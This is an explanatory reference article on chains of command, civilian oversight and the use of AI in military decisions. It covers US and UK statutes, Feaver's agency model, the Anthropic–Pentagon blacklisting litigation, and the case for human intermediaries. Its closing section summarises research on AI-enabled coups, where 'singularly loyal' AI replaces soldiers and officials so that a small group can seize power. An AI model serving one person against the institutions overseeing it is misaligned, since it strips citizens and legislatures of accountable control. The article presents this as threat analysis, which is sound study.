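# Chain of command and civilian oversight over military AI decisions

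## How military orders travel and where AI enters

A chain of command is the line of people through whom authority to order military action passes, from the head of government down to the operator who releases the weapon. In a democracy, a civilian heads that chain, and elected or appointed civilians have the final say over the armed forces, while officers advise them and carry out their orders. Political scientists call this civilian control. Armed forces now use AI software to find targets, draft plans and steer weapons. The same software could let a president, a minister or a senior commander carry out an order without the officers, lawyers and officials who normally handle it on its way down. This could strengthen or weaken civilian control, depending on what those people do with the order while they have it.

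### Civilian control and accountable control

Two American books shaped the modern study of the subject, and Rosa Brooks summarises their disagreement in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy* (2025). Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) called for separate spheres, in which civilians settle politics and strategy and officers, as a profession with its own expertise, manage the use of force. Morris Janowitz's *The Professional Soldier* (1960) treated military decisions as political by nature and called for civilians and officers to make them together. On Huntington's view, a president should probably let officers choose among the targets a program proposes, whereas on Janowitz's the president might well take part in the choice.

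Risa Brooks argues in *Civil–Military Relations in Democracy* that civilian control is better understood as a process in which elected leaders, with their staffs and civil servants, scrutinise what the military plans and does. Most people equate control with the military obeying civilian orders, but Brooks considers that view too thin and argues that open disobedience is rare in democratic armed forces. She uses India as a cautionary case. According to Anit Mukherjee, civil servants there are firmly in charge but discount what officers tell them, which harms procurement, operations and defence planning.

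Accountable control is narrower than civilian control because it also requires that the person who decides can be identified, questioned, and removed or punished. Civilians can have the final say without that accountability. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States carried out drone strikes and cross-border raids with a shifting mix of military special forces and paramilitary officers from the Central Intelligence Agency. Executive branch officials often decided case by case which of the two would lead, and Brooks writes that they frequently used loopholes in the rules on reporting to Congress to avoid oversight. Civilians had the final say over these operations, but Congress lost the chance to find out who had decided and to ask why.

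### The American chain

Suppose a president wants an enemy missile depot destroyed. Under section 162 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the order goes from the President to the Secretary of Defense, and then to the commander of a combatant command. A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from several services in one region or for one task. There are 11, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Each commander is a four-star officer whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms.

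Congress wrote this route into law in the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that before then, the chiefs of the Army, Navy and other services had no command authority over operations, but their executive and administrative duties towards the joint commands gave them influence over operations. Some observers traced the failed hostage rescue in Iran in 1980 and the troubles of the Marine deployment in Beirut in 1983 to confusion about whether the services or the joint commanders were in charge. Advocates of direct command can fairly cite this history as precedent, because the present chain is partly the work of people who thought that when too many people handled an order, it was hard to tell whose order it was.

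The Secretary is the first person who can question the order to strike the depot, and can hold it back while asking what the strike is for and what the enemy will do next. The President will probably replace a Secretary who refuses outright.

The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, is outside the chain of command. Section 163 allows the President to send orders through the Chairman and allows the Secretary to assign him to oversee the combatant commands, but neither step gives him authority to command. He can question the intelligence, pass on the commander's doubts and advise against the strike, but he cannot stop it. A president who doesn't want the Chairman's questions can send the order without going through him.

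The combatant commander can send questions back up the chain of command and has wide freedom in running the command below. Section 164 lets the commander set the chain of command within the command, assign functions to subordinate commanders and suspend subordinates. The statute names three people, the third being the combatant commander. From there down, this serving officer largely decides how many others will handle the depot order and whether software does some of their work.

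Sections 162 and 163 do not provide for legal review, refusal or a written record of the order. Those safeguards depend on other rules. American military criminal law, for instance, punishes disobedience only of lawful orders, which leaves room to refuse an unlawful one. Uniformed lawyers advise on which orders are lawful, but the President can dismiss them at will. Brooks lists the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force among the officers whom President Trump dismissed in the first two months of his second term.

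The statutory chain is also only a default. Section 162 introduces it with "Unless otherwise directed by the President", and section 164 similarly qualifies the commander's authority over subordinate forces, but allows either the President or the Secretary to direct otherwise. The text leaves a president considerable room to create a shorter route for orders about AI systems.

Congress can ask questions, but it has limited information. The plan that assigns missions and forces to the combatant commands is classified. The Pentagon notifies and briefs Congress on significant revisions, but legislators take no part in the review that produces them. The Congressional Research Service also found no publicly accessible way for Congress to directly track each command's funding.

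### The British chain

Britain reorganised its Ministry of Defence in March 2025, and older descriptions of the structure are out of date, according to a notice on the ministry's *How Defence Works*. The fullest account of the steps an order follows is still the doctrine in the ministry's *Legal Support to Joint Operations* (2018), although some of the headquarters in it have since changed place.

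In Britain the depot order begins with the Prime Minister, who can commit forces alone under the royal prerogative, powers that ministers exercise in the Crown's name without an Act of Parliament. A Prime Minister normally acts with the agreement of Cabinet colleagues and sometimes after a debate in Parliament. The Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, advises on whether there is a legal basis for using force at all. This is a serious early check, but the public can rarely judge it because governments seldom disclose the advice.

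The Defence Secretary directs the operation and sets the constraints on force. *Decision-making within government*, a section of the Iraq Inquiry's report on Britain's part in the 2003 war, describes how ministers settle the size of the force and the rules of engagement after taking legal advice. Rules of engagement are orders that set out when, where and against whom troops may use force. The Defence Secretary answers to Parliament for the result, under the convention of ministerial responsibility. An older edition of the UK Ministry of Defence's *How Defence Works* states the underlying principle that a Member of Parliament commands the armed forces, as a representative of the people. A Defence Secretary who objects to the strike can argue the point in Cabinet, ask for more advice or resign.

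The Chief of the Defence Staff, the professional head of the armed forces, then turns the political decision into a written directive. It covers the results that ministers want, the legal position, any rules of engagement and the command arrangements, so it is both an order and a record of what ministers decided. Both the Chief and the American Chairman can question the depot order, but only the Chief is in the chain of command. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Accounting Officer System Statement* (2026), the Chief leads the new Military Strategic Headquarters, which commands the armed forces. General Sir Richard Barrons, a co-author of Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025, told BFBS Forces News that the review put the heads of the Navy, Army and Air Force under the Chief's command for the first time.

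The directive goes to the Chief of Joint Operations at the Permanent Joint Headquarters, whose staff, including lawyers, write a second directive for the task force commander. A UK Government press release indicates that operations through that headquarters now fall under Cyber & Specialist Operations Command. The task force commander plans the strike with a core planning group that includes a legal adviser.

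Someone must then approve the target itself. The rules of engagement and a separate targeting directive specify who may do so and how far down that person may delegate the power. A British officer with authority to approve attacks generally has independent legal support. The lawyer advises the officer, who makes the decision. Difficult questions can go up to the ministry's lawyers and, where the consequences might be important, to the Attorney General's level, but this takes time. A planned strike on a depot would normally also go before a targeting clearance board, with a formal estimate of the harm to civilians. Troops already in combat can skip the board and the estimate, but they must still verify the target and limit collateral damage.

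Everyone in the British armed forces must obey lawful orders and refuse manifestly unlawful ones. The duty to refuse covers plainly criminal orders but does little for an operator who merely has doubts. Under the doctrine, a court or an investigation may also obtain commanders' notes and retained papers, subject to security clearance by the chain of command, and commanders may have to give evidence in person. A strike order therefore generates records as it passes down the chain, and the ministry has a large say in who reads them.

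### Where AI enters the same order

Software can enter the depot order at three points, and it displaces different people at each.

Decision-support systems are used before anyone approves a target. They gather satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals, and propose a target, such as a building they identify as a depot, for a person to accept or reject. Maven, the targeting platform that American forces used in the war with Iran, is one such system. The officer who approves the target has the same authority as before, but analysts used to build the case for a target and could tell the officer how sure they were and what they had left out. If the software does most of that work, how well the officer can question a proposal depends on what the software displays and whether anyone nearby understands how it produced the proposal.

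Planning agents, programs that carry out a series of planning steps on their own, work out how to strike. British joint planning has eight stages, from first instructions to later revision. A planning agent fits most naturally into the third, fourth and fifth, in which staff develop, analyse and compare possible courses of action. The commander chooses one at the sixth. Today the legal adviser joins the staff during the middle stages, helps wargame the options and points out legal problems early, so that staff don't waste time on plans they could not lawfully carry out. If an agent drafts a dozen plans in a few minutes, the lawyer gets them all finished and has very little time to review them, unless someone has built the legal limits into the agent beforehand.

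AI enters last through autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated them. If the missiles have left the depot on trucks and scattered across a valley, a commander might send a group of drones to search the valley for two hours and attack launchers of a given type. The drones' software would then choose which vehicles to hit and when.

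Decision support and autonomous weapons differ in what the last human decision covers. With decision support, a person approves a specific building, while with an autonomous weapon, a person approves a type of target, an area and a period, and the software chooses specific targets within those limits. The British rules of engagement and targeting directive cover when force is allowed, who or what forces may attack, and how. For autonomous drones, people have to apply those rules before launch to every vehicle the drones might meet. The lawyer's chance to object and the operator's chance to refuse also come earlier. After launch, there may be nobody who can do either unless the designers kept a way to recall the drones.

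The boundary between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons is less clear in practice than in their definitions. If an operator accepts every proposal after a glance, a decision-support system works almost like an autonomous weapon. Finding out how often this happens requires evidence about how carefully operators check proposals.

AI may also unsettle the top of the chain of command. In a War on the Rocks essay, *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations*, Risa Brooks predicts that civilians will find it harder to test military advice that rests on machine output. They will need technical training to oversee it, and may suspect officers of using the technology as cover to get the policy they prefer. She suggests that sceptical civilians could respond by seeking their own machine advisers. This is one way the direct channel could develop.

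### Five kinds of direct channel

A direct channel is any arrangement that lets a leader or commander see, task, configure or control an AI system, or the office that runs it, without going through the usual intermediate levels. These arrangements have little in common, and people who argue about "direct control" often have different ones in mind. The five-part classification below was made for this reference and does not come from any statute or doctrine. Three of the examples are invented to show the arrangement in its simplest form.

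| What the leader or commander does | Example | Link that drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Views the system's output | A prime minister watches the list of proposed targets change on a screen (invented) | The staff who check reports and brief ministers |
| Tasks the system | A carrier group's commander tells an AI system to "protect the carrier", a case that Risa Brooks imagines in War on the Rocks | The subordinate commanders who now coordinate the defence |
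| Sets its parameters | A defence minister enters a new limit on civilian casualties into the targeting software (invented) | The officers and lawyers who turn a political limit into orders |
| Has the AI office report straight to the top | The Pentagon's office for unmanned systems answers to the Deputy Secretary of Defense | The separate services' leaders, as a level of supervision |
| Holds administrative control | A president's staff keep the accounts that decide who may log in, which version runs and what the system logs (invented) | The administrators who could deny access or preserve a record |

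A live screen lets a leader bypass the usual briefing channel, even though viewing looks like the most innocent kind of involvement because the leader gives no order. In the British system of 2018, the ministry's crisis organisation handled all briefings up to ministers. A minister who watches a live screen instead gets information faster, and perhaps more candidly, but loses the person who would have mentioned that the software often confuses fuel trucks with launchers. A leader who can watch a strike take shape may also soon want to direct it.

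Automating tasking removes more human judgment from the chain of command. In the carrier example, several officers would each have turned part of the aim into instructions for ships and aircraft, and any of them could have asked what counted as a threat. When an AI system does this work, its design and settings determine what counts as a threat.

Setting parameters for the use of force is an established practice that predates AI. British doctrine describes rules of engagement as one of the key means of political control over force, and ministers change them. BFBS Forces News' *Turning the tide* reports that Defence Secretary John Healey announced new rules for the Royal Navy on monitoring and tracking Russian warships. Such a change ordinarily reaches a ship as an order, which officers read, interpret and sometimes query. If a minister could type it into software, it might take effect on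 every connected system at once. That would strengthen political control in one respect, but a badly worded limit would spread just as fast, with no one in between responsible for catching the mistake.

The reporting line is the only example in the table from a working institution. According to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth placed the department's unmanned and autonomous systems under a single office in the summer of 2026. The office oversees their development, purchase, fielding and upkeep, and reports directly to the Deputy Secretary, Steven Feinberg. Traditionally, each service has managed such programmes for its own forces. Strike orders do not pass through the office, so the reporting line affects who chooses and supplies the weapons more than who fires them. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth then announced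 an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with powers resembling those of a service. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already included a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command in its version of the annual defence bill, so Congress may also influence the design.

Administrative control is the hardest to see from outside. Someone can change permissions or switch off logging without giving a military order, so no officer has an order to refuse, and investigators may find no evidence. It may be the most dangerous of the five for accountable control because it lets people alter the records of their own conduct.

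People hold four views on who should command military AI and who should answer for it. Some think elected leaders should command it directly. Others think intermediaries make control accountable. A third group wants commanders to decide within political limits, and a fourth wants ministers and legislatures to set the rules and answer for the results. These groups disagree on five questions: whether past direct channels strengthened or weakened control; whether today's direct reporting lines bypass accountable institutions; whether people who approve actions at AI speed are still making decisions; whether people can still refuse an order when software carries it out; and whether outside overseers have the means to check military AI.

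## The view that elected leaders should command military AI directly

Supporters of direct command argue that voters choose a president knowing that the president will command the armed forces, and can vote that person out. Voters do not elect the general who slows an order down, the lawyer who adds a week of review or the contractor whose software refuses a task. On this view, anyone who can stall a lawful order has a power that voters never gave them, and software that reduces the number of people needed to carry out the order makes the country more democratic.

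Supporters of direct command argue that it makes accountability clearer, because a short chain of command leaves one obvious person to blame. Alexander Hamilton made a similar argument in *Federalist* No. 70 (1788), defending a single president over an executive council partly because people who share executive power can blame each other, and the public can't tell who was at fault. A supporter today would say the same of a strike order that has passed through many offices.

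The Trump administration holds a version of this view. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* describes a chain of command that runs from the American public, through the President it elected, to the warfighter. According to MeriTalk, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and the department, "not a tech company". Both statements are about who holds authority, and neither requires the president to pick targets personally. Someone could accept them and still want staff officers to check every target.

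Supporters of direct command don't want officers to carry out plainly criminal orders. They disagree with their critics about who should decide whether an order is lawful when the law is unclear, and how long that person may take to decide.

### Feaver's agency model

The most useful theory for this view comes from the political scientist Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003), a book about civil-military relations in general. Feaver borrowed the principal-agent problem from economics, in which a principal hires an agent who knows more about the job and may want something different. In his model, the civilian leader is the principal and the military is the agent.

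Officers "work" when they do what civilians want in the way civilians want it, and "shirk" when they don't. A general who works eighteen hours a day is still shirking if he inflates the number of troops an operation needs to dissuade the president from ordering it, leaks a plan to the press, or carries out an order so slowly that it no longer matters. Civilians choose how closely to monitor officers, who then work or shirk depending on what they expect civilians to notice and punish. Feaver holds that civilians have a "right to be wrong" because, although officers may understand a war better, the people whom voters can remove should decide which risks to run.

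In its simplest form, an officer complies when

*p* × *c* > *g*

where *p* is the chance that civilians detect the evasion, *c* is the cost of the punishment and *g* is what the officer gains by evading.

In an example with invented numbers, an officer who dislikes an order gains 10 by quietly evading it and loses 40 if civilians catch and punish him. With paper reports and occasional visits, they catch one evasion in five. The expected punishment is 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is less than 10, so he evades. If an AI system logs every action in the headquarters and the chance of detection rises to 0.5, the expected punishment becomes 0.5 × 40 = 20, and he complies.

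The officer switches to obeying once the probability of detection passes 0.25. To get the same result without better monitoring, the president would have to raise the punishment above 50, perhaps by dismissing people instead of reprimanding them, and would lose experienced officers. Software monitoring looks like an easier way to secure obedience.

The gain is less certain than it looks from the arithmetic. A log only helps if someone reads it. If the software records everything but the president's staff can review only a fifth of the entries, detection is back at about 0.2. The president also has to punish the evasions he detects. If he punishes only two in five, the expected penalty falls to 0.5 × 0.4 × 40 = 8, and the officer evades again. Feaver stressed this point, arguing that the military resisted President Clinton partly because officers expected him not to punish them.

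Close monitoring could also discourage behaviour a president should want. Suppose an officer delays a strike for twenty minutes because a bus has pulled up beside the target, and the delay appears in the log. If the staff who read the log can't tell caution from obstruction, the officer faces the same expected penalty of 20 for checking as for evading, and may stop checking.

### Cohen's case for questioning commanders

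Eliot Cohen, a historian of strategy, argued in *Supreme Command* (2002) that civilians should be deeply involved in military detail. He rejected Huntington's idea of separate spheres for politicians and officers. Cohen studied Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion, and found that all four pressed their commanders hard. He called the relationship an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak bluntly and often, and the civilian has the last word.

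One of his examples is a 1941 army exercise that assumed a German force of several divisions, including armour, had landed on the Norfolk coast. Churchill asked what ships the planners had given the Germans, and how those ships had got past the Royal Navy. In 1947 Ben-Gurion spent weeks questioning the officers of the Haganah, the Jewish militia that became Israel's army, about its weapons and training, and concluded that it was unready for the war he expected.

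AI would make some of this easier. During a meeting with a general, a president could ask a system to list the assumptions behind a plan or rerun it with half the ships. But Churchill's questions were useful partly because he put them to General Alan Brooke, who commanded the forces that would have met an invasion and was willing to argue back. The leaders Cohen studied also mostly worked through commanders, and replaced those who failed. His book is good support for a leader who watches a system's output and questions officers about it, but weak support for one who tasks the system without them, because that leader would have no one to have the dialogue with.

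### Officials who frustrated presidents

Supporters of direct command draw their best-known recent example from James Jeffrey, a former American envoy for Syria. President Trump moved to withdraw American troops from Syria in 2018 and again in 2019, and then agreed to leave about 200. In November 2020, as he left office, Jeffrey told the news site Defense One that the real number was much higher. "We were always playing shell games to not make clear to our leadership" how many troops were there, he said.

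Jeffrey was defending his record when he said this. Each time Trump wanted to leave, officials came back with better arguments for staying, and Trump accepted them. Jeffrey thought the resulting stalemate, which denied Russia and the Syrian government a full victory, served the United States well.

The arguments were legitimate, and Cohen would have approved of them, but the shell games were illegitimate because a president can't decide whether to keep troops in a country without knowing how many are there. In Feaver's terms, both the civilian official and whoever supplied the figures were shirking. Direct access to deployment records might well have exposed this, though records include only the troops their categories cover. In December 2024 the Pentagon disclosed that it had about 2,000 troops in Syria, after saying for months that it had 900, and explained that the rest were on temporary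 rotations. A dashboard that left out temporary rotations would have given the president the same wrong number.

Other cases are less clear. Bob Woodward's *Fear* (2018) describes an April 2017 phone call, after a chemical attack in Syria, in which Trump told Defense Secretary James Mattis to have President Assad killed. In Woodward's account, Mattis agreed on the call, then told an aide that they would not do it. Mattis dismissed the book as fiction. Trump at first denied that the idea had come up, but in 2020 he said that he had wanted to kill Assad and that Mattis had opposed it. A standing executive order forbids assassination, but lawyers could disagree about whether it covers such a strike. People who believe Woodward's account can therefore disagree about whether Mattis defied the president or did his job.

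The complaint has come up under more than one president. In 2009 President Obama's advisers suspected senior officers of trying to limit his choices on Afghanistan, through a leaked assessment and a set of options that all leaned towards more troops. Robert Gates, then Defense Secretary, denied in his memoir *Duty* (2014) that the officers had coordinated a campaign. Whatever the officers' motives, Obama could have asked an AI planning agent of his own for options that nobody had drafted.

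These stories come from interviews, memoirs and journalists' sources, so they cover only cases that someone disclosed. They show that officials sometimes withhold information from a president, but not how often they do it or whether it does more harm than good.

### What NSPM-11 orders

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, is the administration's fullest official statement on the subject. It orders the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, replaces a Biden-era memorandum, and gives the Defense Secretary 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

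The memorandum attributes public trust in the military to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out the mission. This description is generous, since Jeffrey describes a break in that chain. The memorandum keeps civilian and military leaders in the chain and does not order anyone to bypass them, whereas the fact sheet goes directly from the President to the warfighter.

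It doesn't protect them either. It defines the chain of command as "the properly designated succession of individuals" through which people exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". The word "individuals" seems to rule out both companies and computer programs as links. But the definition doesn't specify how many people the succession needs, so a chain of two would fit. Nor does it specify who designates the succession, and American law already lets a president direct a different route from the usual one. The objective must be lawful, but the definition doesn't specify who judges whether it is.

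The passage on suppliers is stricter. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no "commercial entity or adversary" can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which missions depend. They must also ensure that no one can materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule concerns what a supplier is able to do, so a company that had built a remote off-switch would have to remove it even if it had promised never to use it. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* points out that a company could not withdraw a deployed model on its own even if it had safety concerns. It is less clear whether the rule covers a usage policy that a company has no technical means of enforcing, though such a policy might support a lawsuit for breach of contract.

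Under a further clause, agency heads must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The clause also covers subcontractors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* takes this to mean companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), describes the test more broadly, as conduct inconsistent with administration policy. The broader reading is closer to the text. The memorandum's policies also forbid unlawful surveillance, so in principle an agency could use the clause against a supplier that helped with it. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year and must report each one within 30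 days to two of the President's assistants, but the clause does not require them to tell Congress.

Under the White House's national security memorandum on AI, commanders and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable" for obligations covering free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, civil liberties and privacy. These obligations mostly concern the rights of Americans and do not cover targeting errors. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that this places accountability inside the military chain of command rather than with an outside regulator. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) describes the memorandum's treatment of constitutional rights as "lip service". The memorandum includes no guidance on what a commander should do if a superior's order conflicts with these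 obligations, and its closing section creates no right enforceable in court. Commanders would therefore be accountable for misuse to superiors who may have ordered it.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The rule on suppliers was obviously aimed at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had spent the previous winter refusing to drop two supplier limits, which are restrictions that an AI company places, by contract or in the model itself, on how a military may use its product.

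Most of what the public knows about the dispute comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The contract terms allowed much that Anthropic forbids its ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these terms and could not see what the Pentagon typed into the model. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, with the same restrictions on use.

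That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's AI platform, and the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Its AI strategy of January 2026 required similar wording in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do when they wrote existing surveillance law. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

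Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met with Anthropic on 24 February 2026. He called its concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until the afternoon of 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would either declare it a supply chain risk or obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Lin later remarked that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

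Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth ordered the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He formally made the designation on 3 March under two statutes, which is why two courts later ruled in opposite ways. According to Lawfare, no American company was known to have received either designation before.

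Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation, and claimed that the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In a later declaration, he traced this claim to a December 2025 meeting where Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. Two days after writing the memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language, saying "we are very close here".

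Lin had already blocked the first designation provisionally on 26 March, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief to the appeals court. On 27 August she ruled for the company on nearly everything. She found that Trump and Hegseth had punished it for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond. The statute behind the first designation concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Anthropic did not fit that description because it had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, and a deployed model does not change until someone replaces it. Lin also noted that nobody disputed that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI elsewhere.

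The federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge to the second designation and in April refused to suspend that designation while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as reluctant to take up "judicial management" of the department's AI supply during a war. On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions and no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions. The majority read this statute as turning "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The company admitted that it trained restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would design the model to refuse work that the contract allowed.

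Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The two courts were partly considering different models. Lin's findings deal with the model already on the Pentagon's computers, which Anthropic cannot change. The majority's fear makes most sense for the next model, which Anthropic will train before the Pentagon sees it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before they approve it, and Lin complained that the government never explained why the tests would miss a hidden restriction. Her point weakens the case for a blacklist, though it doesn't prove that the tests would catch everything.

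On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request. For now, the September ruling stands. Contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but other federal agencies may use it.

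### Whether a supplier's limits put it in the chain

The Pentagon objects to a company having any say in how the military uses AI, whether or not the military wants to do what the company forbids. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denying any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The argument is that voters can't dismiss a company's chief executive, and a company that sets two limits this year may set five the next. At the appeals hearing in May, the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

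Amodei replied that private companies do not make military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that he distinguished "high-level usage areas" from operational decisions. The distinction has some merit. An aircraft manufacturer does not become part of the air force's chain of command by stating a maximum speed, and a warning that Claude is too unreliable to choose whom to kill is likewise a statement about a product's limits.

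The comparison works less well for surveillance, where Amodei objected partly because Congress had not updated the law. That is a political judgement about what the government should be allowed to do. The telephone call is also awkward for the company. With a fixed limit, a commander knows in advance what the product won't do and can plan around it. If he has to ring the supplier for an exception during an operation, the supplier is deciding about that operation. By offering to be flexible, Anthropic made itself look more like part of the chain of command than if it had simply refused. But the main evidence for the offer is Michael's declaration, and Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that the company wanted any further part in operational decisions.

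A supplier's limits give it more power when the military can't easily replace it. The fact sheet lists agreements with eight AI companies in May 2026 to put their systems on classified networks, which makes Anthropic's supposed veto look weak. But Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that American forces used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed. A military can't switch suppliers in the middle of a campaign. This is a fair reason to forbid remote off-switches and to settle usage terms before anyone depends on the software, but a poor reason to punish a company that states its terms openly and offers to help the military change suppliers.

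Both sides might do better to leave the two limits to Congress. The Pentagon wanted a clause allowing "all lawful uses", and what that covers depends on the law at the time. If Congress banned the mass analysis of Americans' data, the ban would bind the President and every supplier at once, and no company would need to write it into a contract. Supporters of direct command could hardly call this undemocratic, since voters elect legislators too. CNA reports that Amodei has called for regulation that covers all the leading American AI companies. Legislation is slow, though, and until Congress acts, the President and the suppliers will go on settling the question between them. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill, but that bill would only deal with how large suppliers report incidents.

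### Who monitors the leader

The main objection to direct command is that it provides for monitoring the military but not the leader. In Feaver's model, the civilian monitors and punishes, and the officer decides whether to obey. But a president is also an agent, whose principals are voters and Congress, and the same inequality applies.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a president gains 10 by giving an unlawful order in secret and loses 40 if Congress finds out. If officers, lawyers and officials handle the order, any of them might testify or keep a copy, and the chance of discovery is 0.4. The expected loss is 16, more than the gain, so the president holds back. If the order goes straight into software whose logs the president's own staff control, the chance of discovery might fall to 0.1 and the expected loss to 4, less than the gain. The president would then be harder to catch,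 even though the same system makes officers easier to catch. People who worry that a leader could use AI to seize power take this reasoning furthest.

Supporters of direct command answer that elections, courts and impeachment already hold the president accountable. The Anthropic case gives them some support. Because the company sued, the government had to produce its emails and internal memoranda, and the judge could see that Michael wrote his justification after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. The statute required consultation and a written finding before the punishment, and the department conceded that it had made procedural errors. But this took six months and a company with the money and legal standing to bring the case. An officer whom a president bypasses to attack a target has lost no contract and would struggle to find a court that would hear him. Supporters who took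 the objection seriously would have to give the logs to someone the president can't dismiss, which would add an intermediary.

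## The view that intermediaries make control accountable

Defenders of intermediaries (the officers, lawyers, officials and operators through whom an order normally passes) are concerned about leaders whom nobody monitors. They argue that leaders have always needed other people's help to use force, and that this need has restrained them even where the written rules were weak.

Suppose a president orders troops to close the legislature the night before a vote. A military lawyer tells him the order is illegal. A staff officer learns of it and could testify later. The headquarters keeps a copy of the order, and the battalion commander can refuse to carry it out. The president might overrule the lawyer, dismiss the commander and find someone else, but each step takes time and lets more people know what he is doing. If software can plan the operation and machines can carry it out, he may not need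 any of these people.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their work, describes another check, which operates before anyone gives an order. A government can't antagonise its soldiers and police too much, or do too much harm to the people they come from, because those forces could overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Automation weakens that check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) extends the reasoning to rival states, suggesting that each country might do best to insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons, even if it doesn't trust those people, because machines without human compassion could be worse.

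### Forethought's argument

The fullest version of this case is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Forethought is a research institute that studies the consequences of advanced AI. The paper is about coups, the extreme case of unaccountable command. It assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and cyber attack, and that could control robots good enough to replace soldiers. The paper acknowledges that the AI of April 2025 was far less capable.

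They begin by observing that even dictators rely on others. Soldiers supply the force, civil servants run the government and workers keep the economy going, so power is spread among many people. Advanced AI could do these jobs instead. Armed forces would have a strong reason to let it, because a country that automates slowly may fall behind faster rivals. Partial automation could be enough for a coup, since some past coups needed only a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

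It then matters whose instructions the machines follow. Forethought calls a system "singularly loyal" if it serves one person or a small group instead of the institution that owns it. Forethought doesn't expect this to happen by default and expects considerable pressure for military systems to obey the law, but it gives three reasons why the pressure might fail. A head of state is often the formal head of the armed forces and can demand obedience on that basis. It is hard to specify what a machine should do when lawful authorities disagree. And in a crisis, a government may deploy weapons before anyone has settled the question.

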